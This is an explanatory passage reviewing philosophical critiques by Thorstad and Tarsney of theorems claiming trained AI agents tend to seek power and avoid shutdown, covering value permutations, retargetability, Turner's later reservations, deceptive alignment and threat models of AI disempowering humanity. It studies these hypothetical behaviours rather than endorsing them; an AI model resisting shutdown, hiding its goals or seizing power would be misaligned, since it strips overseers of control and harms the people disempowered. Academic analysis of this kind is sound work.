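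He thinks the most natural reading of the theorem is that such an agent is lucky. With a slightly different design or training environment, it could easily have had the same values in a different order, and then it would probably have avoided shutdown. If so, someone who trains many such agents should expect many of them to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad answers with an example about himself. He can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. He finds it implausible that different parents, genes and upbringing could easily have given him the two values the other way round, even if some people have had such values. If he could also blackmail or murder her, which he values at −150 and −500, then 18 of the 24 arrangements of his values would favour a crime, but he would be hardly any more likely to have grown up a criminal.

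He mistakenly describes the theorem as a claim about "most involutions" of an agent's values. The theorem counts all permutations, as does his own definition earlier in the paper. The proof uses an involution only to pair up reward functions. In his shutdown example, counting all permutations makes the majority larger. Eight states have 764 involutions, including the identity, and by average reward, staying on is strictly better under 482 of them (63 per cent), compared with 72 per cent of all permutations.

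The objection still holds after this correction, because it doesn't depend on how large the majority is. Thorstad argues that training doesn't choose among the arrangements at random, and this applies whether the arrangements are the 40,320 permutations or the 764 involutions.

It doesn't follow that harmful values are unlikely, and Thorstad argues for that claim separately. He writes that a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect moral learning and training data to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. He accepts that learned goals can go wrong, as when an agent that had learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. But he points out that such examples come from very simple systems, and he expects broader training to make these errors rarer.

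As part of his evidence, he asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise the problem when someone described it, which a simple game-playing agent could not. The answer is much weaker evidence of what a system would do during a long task in which nobody asked the question.

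Thorstad focuses on the 2021 theorems and says that many of his remarks should carry over to later ones. Krakovna and Kramar have a partial answer, since they keep the rewards of the training states fixed and permute only the rest. But the old lady may be new to Thorstad too, and his values still apply to her because they concern help and harm, which he has encountered before. Similarly, a trained agent's response to a new situation probably depends on features that the situation shares with its training.

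CoinRun shows that an agent can learn the wrong feature, but there were few alternatives in that case, and someone could have listed them in advance by asking which features always occurred together in training. One could make a similar list for a real system and work out what each candidate goal implies about shutdown. A single candidate that favoured avoiding shutdown might be enough to make the result worrying, but the result might also be reassuring despite a million permutations of the reward function that favoured avoiding it.

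In a 2024 note on his 2021 post about orbits, Turner writes that the technical explanations are correct but that he no longer endorses the post, because its speculation seems wrong. His example is the post's remark about the prevalence of deceptive alignment, in which a system hides unintended goals. In another warning on the same page, he says the post was mistaken to treat reward functions as specifying goals. Reward changes a network during training, and Turner now compares it to a learning rate that varies from one piece of data to the next.

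Retargetability is about how the trained policy changes when designers change the reward, so it doesn't require the agent to want reward. But an orbit of training rewards is not an orbit of goals the agent might have, which affects how to interpret the theorems, though not the proofs. Turner and Tadepalli said in a 2022 footnote that capable algorithms need not produce agents that optimise their reward. They still speculated that different rewards would give agents different internal goals, and their prediction about power-seeking depends on that speculation.

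### From avoiding shutdown to taking power

Thorstad argues that even if a trained system tends to keep its options open, this is far from the claim behind the most serious warnings, that many intelligent agents would pursue some goals to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. He writes that he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show both that the system tends to seek power and that it gives too little weight to what would be sacrificed to get it.

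He also thinks that the shutdown result does not fill this gap. It helps answer people who say that we could simply switch off a system that was trying to disempower us, but it does not show that a system would try. In the theorems, an agent gains power when it becomes better able to achieve a range of goals, and this applies equally to an agent that wants to save the whales.

This may understate the importance of shutdown. Operators who can't switch a system off have lost control of it in one important respect, whatever its goals are. But how much else they lose depends on how the system avoids shutdown and what it does afterwards, and the theorem covers neither. A Markov decision process has a single agent, and the people around it appear only in the transition probabilities, so the model can't represent them losing power.

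Turner and colleagues conjecture that, for γ close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They offer this as an extrapolation and don't prove it. Thorstad replies that the conjecture would at least need an argument that keeping options open requires taking resources from people. He cites Gallow's point that a world without humans might leave an agent fewer choices.

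Disempowering humanity would also presumably take a long series of actions, and, as on the one-way street, a majority at each step doesn't imply a majority for the whole series. Turner has listed a similar limit of his results, which is that most goals may favour gaining power in one situation without favouring it in most situations.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* gives an example in which one agent's power takes nothing from anyone else. Some friends are ordering pizza, and each would accept any toppings another suggested. Each can therefore get any possible order placed, so all have absolute power over the pizza at once. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person's power would limit another's. Whether an agent harms people by gaining power thus depends on how far their wishes conflict with the agent's. Tarsney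 leaves it to others to work out when disempowering people becomes a convergent goal.

### Options that power cannot rank

To predict that an agent will choose the option with more power, one also has to know which option that is. Tarsney calls an agent "random" if its goals are drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of goals, and gives zero probability to complete indifference. He proves that no ranking of all possible options correctly predicts, for every such distribution, which of two options a random agent is more likely to choose.

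His proof compares two kinds of control. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other option lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. The table gives the expected utility of each option for two sorts of agent.

| What the agent wants | Ruling out one outcome | Making one outcome more likely |
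|---|---|---|
| Any outcome except one (utility 1 for nine, 0 for one) | 1 | 0.92 |
| One particular outcome (utility 1 for one, 0 for nine) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Permuting the utilities in either row changes which outcome the agent cares about, but not which option it prefers. So each row represents a whole orbit in which every agent prefers the same option, and that option differs between the two orbits. An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. Without knowing which sort of agent it is, we can't say which option gives it more useful power. Most real choices involve this kind of trade-off, because each option rules out something that another allows.

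Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility would do better with any other option, so the difficulty disappears in this case. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in what an option offers changes its expected utility only slightly.

Even then, an agent may not take risks for it. Suppose the agents in the table can also bid for absolute power, but get a utility of 0 if the bid fails. The agent that wants one particular outcome expects a utility of at most 0.25 without the bid, so it will bid if the chance of success is above 25 per cent. The agent that is content with any of nine of the ten outcomes can already be sure of getting one of them, so it will not accept any risk of failure.

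Tarsney says that even a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry. He thinks it would be more useful to know how likely such an agent is to seek power when it will probably fail and failure would have serious consequences. Calculating that probability requires a distribution over the agent's goals, and he does not claim that the goals of real systems are even roughly random.

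We could also infer relatively little from his results about future systems in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't control everything and pursuing power means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life.
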